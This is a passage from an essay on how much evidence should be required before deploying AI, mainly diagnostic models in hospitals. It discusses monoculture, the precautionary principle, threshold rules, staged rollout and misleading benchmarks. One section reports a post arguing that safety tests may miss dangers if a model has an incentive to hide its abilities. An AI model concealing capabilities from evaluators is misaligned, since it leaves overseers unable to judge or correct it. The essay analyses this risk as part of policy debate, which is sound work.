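If each missed infection does the same damage regardless of how many others there are, the doctors and the model are equally bad. But infections spread, so 100 missed cases in one week may do far more than ten times the damage of ten. The last row assumes that harm grows with the square of the misses. If it does, the shared model would have to cut its error rate from 10% to about 1.1% to match the doctors. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) makes the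 same kind of assumption about farms that all use too much fertilizer because they follow one model.

The shared model also makes a second opinion useless, because the next hospital gives the same answer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes this problem for people who try another provider, and adds that the harm can fall on the same people or groups each time.

The example exaggerates the difference. Real doctors read the same textbooks and would also do worse in the week of the unusual strain, and a real model would probably catch some of the patients. The example also leaves out Slotkin's point that a company can correct every copy at once. If the company fixes the model after its first bad week, the model misses 100 patients in total, while the doctors keep missing about 520 a year.

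A lot depends on how soon somebody notices a failure. Everyone notices a car stopped in the middle of an intersection, but a wrong diagnosis is harder to notice once the patient has gone home, especially if no nearby hospital uses a different method that would have caught it.

Buying from several developers offers limited protection against shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so the problem might persist as models improve.

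*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Weak models in the group presumably explain some of that shortfall, but if the models' errors had been independent, most of them would have cancelled out.

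Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. They accept that using many algorithms has an informational advantage, provided that the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. When an AI clearly beats the alternatives, that condition fails, and the harm from correlated error has to be weighed against the benefit of better performance. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that a more accurate algorithm can still lower the overall quality of decisions once everybody adopts it. In the infection example, this happens if the model's error rate is between 1.1% and 10%. It requires harm that rises steeply with the number of simultaneous mistakes.

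### Harm that people can't undo or didn't choose

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that decision-makers who expect to learn more later should give extra weight to options they can reverse. For example, they should give extra weight to leaving a rainforest standing, because cutting it down rules out nearly every other use of it.

With AI, it is less obvious which option is reversible. A hospital can switch off a diagnostic model in an afternoon, but it can't easily rehire the nurses it let go or restore the skills its staff have lost. A patient's death is also irreversible if it happens because the hospital waited to adopt the model. Irreversibility therefore seems to be a better reason to keep experienced staff and the old procedures during the first years of use than to keep the model out.

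The argument from consent has a similar problem. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticises the usual weighing of costs and benefits because it adds them up regardless of who gets them, or whether people took a risk willingly or had it imposed on them. But an emergency patient chooses neither the hospital's triage software nor the exhausted doctor, so the lack of consent alone is no reason to prefer the doctor. It does support telling patients about the software and giving them a say in how the hospital uses it. Sunstein mentions a version of the precautionary principle that would require this kind of disclosure from people who expose others to a possible risk.

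A better average can also conceal harm to a minority. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 20% of patients in every group, while a model misdiagnoses 30% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients and 12% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, the model reduces the number of misdiagnoses from 200 to 138, but raises it from 20 to 30 in the smaller group.

The Boston study had 76 patients, so a group that size would have included about eight people, far too few to reveal the problem. The argument about who has the data applies here too, because only the hospital and the developer could collect enough cases and break the results down by group. Doctors may also do worse for some groups than for others, so the fair comparison is with the care that the same group gets now.

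### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle and considers it a truism, though not everyone agrees with it. In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly steps against global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem. He rejects the strong version, under which governments must regulate anything that might harm people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this version gives no guidance because every option carries some risk, so it ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

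One of his examples is the "drug lag". A government that demands long testing before approving a drug protects people from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. Another example is arsenic in drinking water. The U.S. government considered lowering the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would have cost over $200 million a year and saved somewhere between five and a little over 100 lives. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the expense could close some local water companies, and that their customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic.

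The objection applies well to medical AI. Showing nurses o1's list may mislead them, but withholding it may lead them to send home someone the model would have flagged. Either choice could kill a patient, so a rule against any risk of death forbids both.

Sunstein suggests that people overlook this partly because they dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. They therefore focus on what a new technology might take from them and neglect what they are missing without it. This resembles the status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord describe.

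### Whether the replies survive a large advantage

Many defenders reply that the precautionary principle applies only to serious threats backed by some minimum of evidence. This answers Sunstein when the precaution is harmless. But the philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that the reply doesn't help much when the precaution could also do serious harm. If that harm meets the same threshold, the principle counts both for and against the precaution. Misdiagnosis is a serious harm whether a nurse or a model is responsible, so a threshold can't separate the two cases.

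Others reply that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel objects that issuing a regulation is an action, so a government is responsible for the harm its regulations cause. Steel's objection seems right about a legislature that bans a diagnostic model. It is less clearly right about a hospital that never buys one, so the distinction may still matter there.

Steel's solution is proportionality, which has two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test. He also holds that uncertainty is never a reason not to act against a serious threat. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains how he applies this to climate change. Warming could severely harm many millions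 of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce the world's output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he doesn't regard as a catastrophe. A rule against possible catastrophes therefore supports the tax and doesn't count against it.

The rule "if a model could plausibly cause deaths, keep it out of hospitals" fails the consistency test, because keeping o1 out could plausibly cause deaths too. The rule could pass if it counted only deaths that would not have happened under current care. But it would then ignore the deaths caused by waiting, which is the narrow attention Sunstein complains about.

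A better way to defend the rule is to apply it to a larger harm, such as the same fatal mistake at hundreds of hospitals before anybody notices. Whether keeping the model out does comparable harm then depends on how many patients it would save, and nobody has measured that for o1. Waymo's cars have a large measured safety advantage, at least for serious injuries, so banning them indefinitely would cause a great deal of the harm the ban was meant to prevent. The rule would still allow compulsory crash reports and independent audits, because they cost little and would cause very few deaths.

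The efficiency requirement also favours modest measures. A hospital could run o1 on incoming records without showing anyone its list of possible diagnoses, then compare the list with the final diagnoses. This would be cheaper than a long moratorium, and the hospital would learn something from it.

Steel also argues from history. He looked at cases that people cite as excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had done something mild, such as putting warning labels on saccharin. Failures to act early, however, often led to serious and lasting harm. But much of this history concerns pollutants and industrial products, where companies made money and other people got ill. A diagnostic model might save the same kind of patients that it puts at risk, so a closer precedent is drug approval, where delay also harms patients.

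The reviewer also objects that Steel counts the same harm two or three times, because he wants cautious scientists to write up the evidence, cautious regulators to assess it and cautious governments to choose the rules. The reviewer adds that "catastrophic" and "irreversible" remain vague. This matters for AI because each side can describe the deaths it worries about as the catastrophe.

The replies justify conditions on deployment much better than they justify bans, and they weaken as the AI's measured advantage in real use grows. They don't show that waiting is safe. The argument that those who hold the information should have to produce the evidence survives Sunstein's objection better, because it doesn't depend on waiting being safe. But producing that evidence takes time, and patients may die in the meantime, so a regulator who relies on this argument also has to limit how much evidence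 to demand.

### General-purpose models

Some people want the same burden for general-purpose models, which can both write software and answer medical questions. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Substack Children of Icarus, criticises treating a model as safe when outside testers have looked for dangerous abilities and found none. It says developers should show that a model is safe, and a government or government-approved body should review the evidence before release.

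The post makes a version of the information argument, that developers have more money, expertise and access to their models than outside testers do. It also argues that tests may miss some dangers, particularly if a model has an incentive to hide them. In that case, a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Third, it argues that the possible loss, the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, is much larger than the gain from having safe AI a few years or decades earlier. The post bases its approach on drug approval by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

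When a diagnostic model outperforms human experts, its score is some evidence of a benefit. A general-purpose model that outperforms professional hackers may be more useful for defending networks, but it is also more dangerous if attackers use it. A developer who reports that result has shown that the model is capable, and may also have given regulators a reason to ask for more evidence of safety.

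Gardiner's conditions for maximin also fit the risk of an AI catastrophe better than they fit decisions in a hospital. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a catastrophe with any confidence, and the worst outcome is clearly unacceptable. But the conditions also require that people care little about the gains they give up, and it is far from obvious that they should, since a huge number of people would die during a few decades without better medicine. One country's rule also wouldn't guarantee safety if developers elsewhere released similar models.

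The comparison with the FDA also has a practical weakness. A drug company knows roughly what kind of trial it has to run, but the post suggested that no one had a concrete answer to what evidence would show that a model is safe. It called for companies to develop the tests and for regulators to "err on the side of caution" until they had. If regulators applied that strictly, it would amount to a ban of unknown length. Supporters can answer, as Arcuri might, that companies have little reason to pay for such tests while they can release their models without them.

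## The case for a burden that varies with stakes, reversibility and evidence

Both positions so far assign the burden of proof before anyone has looked at a particular system. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Brian Tomasik gives an example of how this can go wrong. A company has invented two pesticides and has one preliminary study of each. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, while pesticide B shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes every chemical is harmful until proven safe has to treat A and B alike, as does one who assumes every chemical is safe until proven harmful. Tomasik would give each pesticide a rough probability of causing cancer, such as 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, and compare its expected harm with its expected benefit.

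For AI, this means neither side carries a fixed burden of proof. The evidence a hospital needs before it uses a model depends on how much patients could gain or lose, how easily the hospital could return to its old procedures, and how much people already know.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a model has beaten doctors on a test, and let *p* be the chance that its advantage is real, meaning that it would carry over to ordinary use. If the advantage is real, using the model brings a gain *G*. If it isn't, using the model causes a loss *L*. On average, the hospital does better by deploying the model when

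*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

or, rearranged, when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 50%, much like the "more likely than not" standard in civil courts. It rises to 75% if the loss would be three times the gain, and to 99% if the loss would be 99 times the gain. Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

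The rule mostly replaces the burden of persuasion. When the evidence leaves the chance at 50%, a court has to decide against whoever had the burden. With the same evidence, a hospital can go ahead if its threshold is 30% and should hold off if it is 80%. But somebody still has to supply the evidence about *p*, *G* and *L*, and under the information argument, that burden of production falls mostly on the developer and the hospital.

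Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2017), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how far the standard of proof for drugs should vary by disease. The usual American trial design accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. They weighed the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, and calculated that this chance should be 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% could therefore be about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and nearly twice too lax for prostate cancer.

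A post on a BMJ blog called a related proposal, to relax the threshold for metastatic pancreatic cancer, "a bad idea". A lower threshold lets through more drugs that don't work, and dying patients would spend some of their remaining time on them. That harm belongs in *L*, though, so the objection seems to be more to the numbers than to the rule.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion by asking when a scientist should accept a hypothesis. Richard Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that nobody ever verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure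 the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves that question.

Carl Hempel called the chance of being wrong about a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take this risk throughout a study, not only when they draw the conclusion. Her example is a 1978 experiment in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave dioxins to rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver for the original study, again in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree and decided by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation as a result.

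A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless raises the risk that the public will get too little protection, and one who calls them all cancerous raises the risk that industry will pay for protection nobody needs. The two graders in the Boston study also often disagreed, but they couldn't tell whose list they were reading, whereas the pathologists could tell from visible liver damage which rats had received the higher doses.

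Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin held that scientists needn't weigh the practical consequences of error, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to decide how to use the science. Rudner had replied that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability, which still requires a value judgement. This reply may not work, since someone can offer an estimate without being committed to its exact value. But the dispute matters less for deployment, because a hospital has to decide whether to use a model whatever form the researchers' report takes. *Inductive Risk* quotes a later passage in which Douglas wrote that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

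### An invented screening programme

Suppose 600 of the people who attend a cancer-screening programme each year have cancer, and the human readers miss 150 of them. An AI has done better than the readers on a test with stored images. If its test result carries over to the programme, it will miss 120 a year, 30 fewer than the readers. If it doesn't, the AI will miss 210, 60 more than the readers. Deployment breaks even when the chance that the result carries over is 60 / (30 + 60), or two-thirds. The programme's managers put that chance at 0.7, so the threshold rule narrowly favours deployment.

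On average the AI would avoid only three missed cancers a year (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 60), or 15 over five years. If the managers had put the chance at 0.6 instead of 0.7, they would expect 30 extra missed cancers over five years, and at 0.8 they would expect to avoid 60. Reasonable people's estimates for a new system could easily differ by that much.

All this assumes that the managers decide once and never look again. If they do, they lose the chance to use what they learn later, as Arrow and Fisher argued about the rainforest. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. A preserved forest may turn out to be worth 320, perhaps because it contains valuable genes, or only 60. Farmland in its place would be worth 140. If the owner waits to find out, she can keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one. The expected value of waiting is 232,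 which is higher than that of clearing the forest at once or committing to keep it for ever.

Economists call the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value". It requires uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and a chance to learn while waiting. If nobody studies the AI during a year's delay, the managers learn nothing and get four years of use instead of five, so the expected benefit falls from 15 to 12.

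But the managers can learn by using the AI as well as by waiting, as long as they count its mistakes and can go back to the readers. The table shows how many missed cancers each of four plans would avoid over five years. Negative numbers are extra missed cancers.

| Plan | Result carries over | Result doesn't carry over | Expected value at 0.7 | Chance needed to beat keeping the readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
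| Deploy everywhere and never check | +150 | −300 | 15 | 67% |
| Try it on a tenth of patients for a year, then decide | +123 | −6 | 84 | 5% |
| Deploy everywhere, catch and reverse a failure after one year | +150 | −60 | 87 | 29% |
| Deploy everywhere, catch and reverse a failure after two years | +150 | −120 | 69 | 44% |

Every row uses the same AI, the same readers and the same estimate of 0.7. The managers gain far more from checking and being able to reverse the decision than they would from refining that estimate to 0.8. Monitoring also lowers the standard of proof. A programme that would catch a failure within a year needs only a 29% chance that the AI works, compared with 67% for one that would never detect it.

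The trial and the full deployment with a one-year check are almost equally good because they differ only in how they treat 90% of the patients for one year, and a 0.7 chance of success is barely above break-even for that year. If catching and reversing a failure takes more than about 14 months, the trial is better.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, found the same pattern for doctors who can order a test before they treat. The doctor should withhold treatment if the chance of disease is below a lower threshold, treat at once if it is above an upper one, and test in between. If the screening programme would need two years to catch a failure, the managers should keep the readers when the chance is below 5%, run the trial when it is between 5% and 81%, and deploy everywhere when it is above 81%.

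The example overstates the trial's value, because it assumes that a year is enough to show for certain whether the AI works. A tenth of the patients would have about 60 cancers, of which the AI would miss about 12 if it works and 21 if it doesn't. Chance alone moves those counts by three or four. If the managers set the cutoff halfway between the two counts, they would reach the wrong answer nearly one time in ten, which would lower the expected 84 to about 70. A larger trial would make a wrong answer less likely, but it would expose more people to an AI that might not work.

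The example also counts only missed cancers. An AI could miss fewer by recalling thousands of healthy people for biopsies, and waiting will not settle how to weigh those biopsies against the extra cancers caught. The OECD mentions a study of forests in Costa Rica that found the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

For cases where the managers have no idea what the chance is, Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, proposes splitting patients between the old and new treatments to limit the largest possible regret, and changing the split as evidence comes in. In the screening example, a third of the patients would go to the AI. The programme would then miss at most 20 more cancers a year than if it had known whether the AI or the readers were better, compared with up to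 30 if it kept the readers for everyone and up to 60 if it used the AI for everyone.

### Moving the burden by stages

People who want a variable burden usually propose stages, where a system has to do well at each stage before it gets more freedom. Some regulators already issue permits for driverless cars this way.

Hospitals usually start by running an AI tool silently, as in the test of o1 on incoming records. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines this as running the tool without showing its outputs to anyone making decisions about care. Patients get the same treatment as before, so the hospital needs to prove very little, and anyone who objects should have to say what the harm would be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle from Alan Randall that supports the same approach: the more evidence a precaution is likely to generate,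 the less evidence of danger a regulator should need before requiring it.

Silent running has its own problems. *The silent trial* tested a model for obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, and counted a case as real if the patient had surgery. But surgery depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes. In the screening programme, if only the AI flags an image as cancer, nobody orders a biopsy, and it could take a year or more to find out whether the AI was right. Silent running also can't show what readers will do when they see the AI's answer, which matters because the doctors who used GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review of such tests found huge variation in methods and no clear guidelines.

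The next stage is a limited release, in which a few sites use the tool and a member of staff reviews every output and can reject it. The hospital first has to show that the tool performed well on the hospital's own patients during silent running. How much more evidence it needs depends on what the tool does. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI that labels anatomy during gall-bladder surgery, recommends stronger evidence the closer an output comes to an irreversible surgical action. A tool that labels a video after the operation would need much less evidence than one that tells the surgeon where it is safe to cut.

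A controlled trial then compares patients whose doctors have the tool with patients whose doctors don't. If the trial shows a benefit, the burden of proof moves to anyone who wants to keep the tool out. They have to explain why the result doesn't apply to their hospital or why the benefit isn't worth having.

After that the tool goes into full use, but the hospital keeps monitoring it. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI for joint replacement, recommends "predefined triggers to retrain, restrict, or withdraw the tool". The screening programme could decide in advance to stop if the AI misses more than 40 of the first 150 cancers, about three months' worth. With this limit, the programme would stop an AI that works about 2% of the time and keep one that doesn't about 2% of the time. If the AI exceeds the limit, the readers take over again, and the burden of proof returns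 to the people who want to switch the AI back on.

As in a drug trial, the managers have to choose both the limit and the number of checks in advance. If they keep checking without adjusting the threshold, the chance of a false alarm may eventually approach certainty, as *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) warns. They could also mistakenly see a success and stop checking.

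Three months of cancers are enough for the calculation, but the managers won't know after three months how many cancers were missed, because a missed cancer may come to light only when the patient falls ill or returns for the next screening. They can shorten the delay by paying a second reader to check a random sample of the images that the AI cleared, so how long a failure goes unnoticed is partly the programme's choice.

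### How far the comparison with drug trials holds

These stages resemble the phases of drug development. Phase I trials test mainly for safety in a few people, phase II trials give an early idea of whether the drug works, and phase III trials compare it with a placebo or the existing treatment in a large group. Companies and regulators keep watching for side effects after approval. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) adapted this scheme to AI. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (Hernandez-Boussard, Landman and colleagues, 2025) did the same, with phases that run from safety to efficacy and then to effectiveness compared with an existing standard.

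AI has a clear advantage over drugs in that it can be tested silently. But a developer may update a model several times during a trial, whereas a drug stays the same, so the review of gall-bladder surgery recommends locking the model before testing it. If every update had to go through the whole process again, patients would always get an old version. Testing each update silently for a while seems a reasonable compromise, though a large change might need a new trial.

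Drug approval is also abrupt. Manski's *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* points out that at most a few thousand patients get a new drug in phase III, and then the regulator decides on a single day whether everyone or no one can have it. Manski would let companies sell a limited quantity for a limited time while longer trials continue, and adjust the quantity as results arrive. *Adaptive licensing* (Eichler et al., 2012) describes similar approaches. Manski adds that wrongly refusing a drug can be harder to correct than wrongly approving it, because once people stop using the drug, no new data arrive to reveal the mistake. A hospital that deletes an AI after a disappointing pilot likewise gets no new data to show whether it was wrong to reject it.

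### Estimates from interested parties

The threshold rule needs numbers, and the people best placed to supply them often want to sell the system. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) examines this problem for drugs. Suppose a trial costs $40 million, approval would bring in $1 billion, and 5% of useless drugs pass. A company that knows its drug is useless can still expect $50 million in revenue, which is more than the trial costs. If many companies run such trials, most of the approved drugs could be useless. The paper suggests that regulators set the pass rate for useless drugs at roughly a quarter of the ratio of trial cost to revenue, which here would be 1%.

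This is rather worrying for AI, because a developer can very cheaply test many versions of a model on stored images and publish the best result. By the same reasoning, the cheaper the test and the more valuable the market, the stricter the pass mark should be.

Monitoring reduces the damage from inflated estimates. If the developer claims 0.9 and the true figure is 0.5, the screening programme still does better with the AI than without it, as long as it catches a failure within two years. But this gives the developer and the hospital a reason to exaggerate how good their monitoring is. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found only limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use. The 87 in the table therefore depends on a skill few hospitals have shown they have. This is the most serious practical weakness of the position, and it suggests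 that a hospital should have to demonstrate its monitoring before it relies on a lower threshold.

### Rare harms

The rule also works badly when the harm is too rare to measure. Douglas notes that an experiment with 50 rats at each dose can't detect a 1% increase in cancer, because there would be about a 60% chance that none of the 50 developed an extra tumour. Larger groups would help, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million when she was writing. The same difficulty arises in the review of gall-bladder surgery, where major bile duct injuries are so uncommon that measuring whether AI prevents them will probably take studies at many hospitals and years of follow-up.

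Suppose a system saves 30 lives a year but might fail in a way that kills 10,000 people. If the chance of this failure is one in a million each year, the expected deaths are 0.01 a year, which is too few to worry about. At one in a hundred, they rise to 100 a year, and nobody should use the system. Yet even at the higher risk, there is a 95% chance that five years will pass without a disaster. Under the staged approach, this system would get more and more freedom while people learned almost nothing about the risk of disaster.

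Tomasik dislikes one-sided burdens. But he thinks expected values themselves justify great caution about new kinds of technology, because a mistake could be permanent while the benefits can usually be postponed, though people may die in the meantime. When the harm is rare and enormous, the threshold is only as reliable as a guess about *L*, and precise-looking arithmetic can hide that.

### Temporary permission that becomes permanent

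In 1988, AIDS activists protested that the FDA was letting people die while it waited for evidence. The agency responded with "accelerated approval", which allows a company to sell a drug on preliminary evidence while it runs a confirmatory trial. This is close to what supporters of a variable burden want for AI. *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025) broadly favours such approvals, but cites a finding that 9 of 46 cancer uses that later got final approval had no statistically significant evidence of benefit in the medical literature. It also cites work showing that companies might delay reporting bad results to put off a withdrawal. The FDA now requires companies to start the confirmatory trial before they get accelerated approval.

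Hospitals could run into the same trouble without anyone behaving badly, because lost staff and skills are hard to get back. If the screening programme has too few practised readers left when someone notices that the AI is failing, it has moved from the table row with 87 towards the row with 15, even if its monitoring works perfectly.

A permission that expires automatically would help, because the deployer would need to present evidence to renew it. But restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* observes that governments rarely repeal regulations, so a decision to regulate also uses up an option. More's rule about setting a trigger for revisiting a decision makes sense for both permissions and restrictions.

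### When a fixed default is better

For many decisions, working out a threshold isn't worth the time. A clinic that wants software to draft its appointment letters can try it, since staff will see most of the mistakes and can stop using it the same day. Allowing tools like this by default is sensible.

For some systems the opposite default is better. If a developer won't share its test data and the hospital can't find out what happened to its patients, any estimate of *p* is nearly useless, and asking for a calculation favors whoever is most willing to invent one. The hospital should keep the system out until that changes. The same goes for a system that could do enormous and irreversible harm at a rate nobody can estimate, because experience with the system would come too late to correct the decision. Sunstein's objection makes this default hard to justify for an ordinary diagnostic tool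 whose failures people can see and undo.

Companies also need to know in advance what they will have to prove. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the regulator announces its policy before the company decides whether to pay for a confirmatory trial, and it does better by keeping to that policy even when it would prefer a stricter one once the results are in. If regulators can change the threshold whenever they like, a developer may decide that an expensive trial isn't worth the risk. Regulators can avoid this by fixing the stages and stopping rules at the start, so that only the evidence varies.

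A regulator who distrusts everyone's probability estimates could, by default, bar live use until the deployer has shown how it will detect a failure, how long detection will take, and who will do the work if it switches the system off. These conditions are easier to check than probabilities, and the screening programme could meet them by keeping enough readers in practice and paying for second readings of a sample of the images that the AI clears.

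## Why a better test score can mislead

The threshold rule depends on *p*, the chance that an AI's advantage on a test carries over to ordinary use. A test can exaggerate that advantage in several ways. Some of these problems go away with a stronger model, but others are faults in the test itself, and a stronger model will score higher without fixing them.

### What the doctors could look up

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system in which a language model plays five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests or arguing against the leading diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published for teaching. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. A separate language model held the full file and released a finding only when the doctor or system being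 tested asked for it or ordered the test. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO, which ran on OpenAI's o3, got 85.5% of the diagnoses right. Twenty-one practising doctors from the U.S. and Britain averaged 19.9%.

In one respect this is more realistic than the Boston study, where o1 worked from notes other people had gathered. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, said in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

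The doctors were at a disadvantage, though. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. This was reasonable, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer, but doctors at work look things up and ask colleagues. All 21 were also generalists (17 in primary care and four in hospitals), who would normally refer cases like these to a specialist. They had instructions to finish as many cases as possible, and spent just under 12 minutes on each.

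(The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI did all 304. This sounds unfair, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so it didn't inflate the gap.)

The peer-reviewed version came out in *Science* on 22 October 2026 with a fairer comparison. MAI-DxO, now running on newer models, got 83% right. Doctors with textbooks and the internet got 36%, and doctors without them got 22%, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). When doctors could look things up, the AI was 2.3 times as accurate as they were, rather than nearly four times.

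A gap of 47 percentage points is still very large. But in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) points out that the comparison did not include specialists or teams of doctors, who usually handle such cases. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

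The right score for an AI to beat depends on who would otherwise see the patient. For a rural clinic with one generalist and an internet connection, 36% may be about right. A university hospital would need to know how its specialists score, and nobody has measured that. A better model would be less likely to score below the specialists, but the hospital still wouldn't know their score.

### Experts who wrote the answers

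If experts wrote the answer key, a model that "beats the experts" has agreed with one group of experts more often than another group did. This is fine when the people who wrote the key knew more than the people taking the test, as in Boston, where the two graders had read each patient's whole record, including what happened later. But for many medical images, the key is what a few radiologists thought after looking at the same picture.

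Suppose a panel of radiologists labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 of them wrong. If models are scored against those labels, one that is right about every patient will score 90%, while one that has learned to copy the panel's mistakes will score 100%. A buyer who chooses by score will get the less accurate model.

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes this problem at a major U.S. hospital where managers were evaluating five AI tools. Every tool had high accuracy when its developer compared it with labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried it out. The managers looked for an explanation and began to doubt the labels. A label records an expert's verdict, but not how uncertain the verdict was or how the expert would handle that uncertainty in practice. The study covers only one hospital and five tools, so it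 can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a buyer who looks only at accuracy figures can miss it.

The test of MAI-DxO has a better answer key, because each published case comes with a final diagnosis based on the full file. Its weak point is the marking. The language model o3 judged whether each answer was close enough to the published diagnosis, and o3 also powered the most accurate version of MAI-DxO. Bias towards its own answers probably doesn't explain much of the result, though. Microsoft's doctors checked 112 of o3's judgements, half on answers from MAI-DxO and half on answers from the human doctors. They disagreed with five, and thought four of those were too strict.

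Better models don't solve this problem and can make it worse. Once a model is more accurate than the people who wrote the answer key, some of its "errors" are correct answers, and the test can no longer measure how good the model is. The remedy is a reference standard that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a biopsy or what happened to the patient over the next year. That takes longer and costs more, which is presumably why so many tests don't use one.

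### How many of the patients are ill

None of the patients in the 304 cases was healthy, so Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in someone who doesn't have one. The Boston study has a milder version of this problem because it included only patients whom the hospital later admitted, while triage nurses also see people who go home.

The chance that a positive result is correct depends heavily on the share of patients who are ill. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have a disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of the people who don't. Developers often test on a set in which about half the patients are ill. In such a set of 1,000 patients, the AI flags 450 of the 500 who are ill and 50 of the 500 who aren't, so 90% of its positive results are correct.

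Suppose a clinic now uses the same AI to screen 1,000 people, ten of whom are ill. It flags nine of the ten, but also 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only nine of its 108 positive results, about 8%, are correct.

The mix of patients can even change who wins. Imagine a more cautious doctor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%:

| | 500 of 1,000 people are ill | 10 of 1,000 people are ill |
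|---|---|---|
| AI: missed cases | 50 | 1 |
| AI: false alarms | 50 | 99 |
| AI: share of positive results that are right | 90% | 8% |
| Doctor: missed cases | 100 | 2 |
| Doctor: false alarms | 10 | 20 |
| Doctor: share of positive results that are right | 98% | 29% |

On the test set the AI makes 100 mistakes and the doctor makes 110, so a newspaper could truthfully report that the AI was more accurate. In the clinic the AI still makes 100 mistakes, but the doctor makes only 22. Whether the doctor is better there depends on the disease and the follow-up. The AI finds one more ill person than the doctor but raises 79 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile if the disease is deadly and the follow-up is a blood test, but it would not be if the follow-up is surgery.

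A better model helps, but it has to be much better. For 90% of the positive results in the clinic to be right, the AI could raise only one false alarm among the 990 healthy people, which is a specificity of 99.9%. Showing that a system is that good also requires testing it on many healthy people. Even if it raised no false alarms among 3,000 of them, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. Tests on 76 or 304 sick patients don't measure the false alarm rate.

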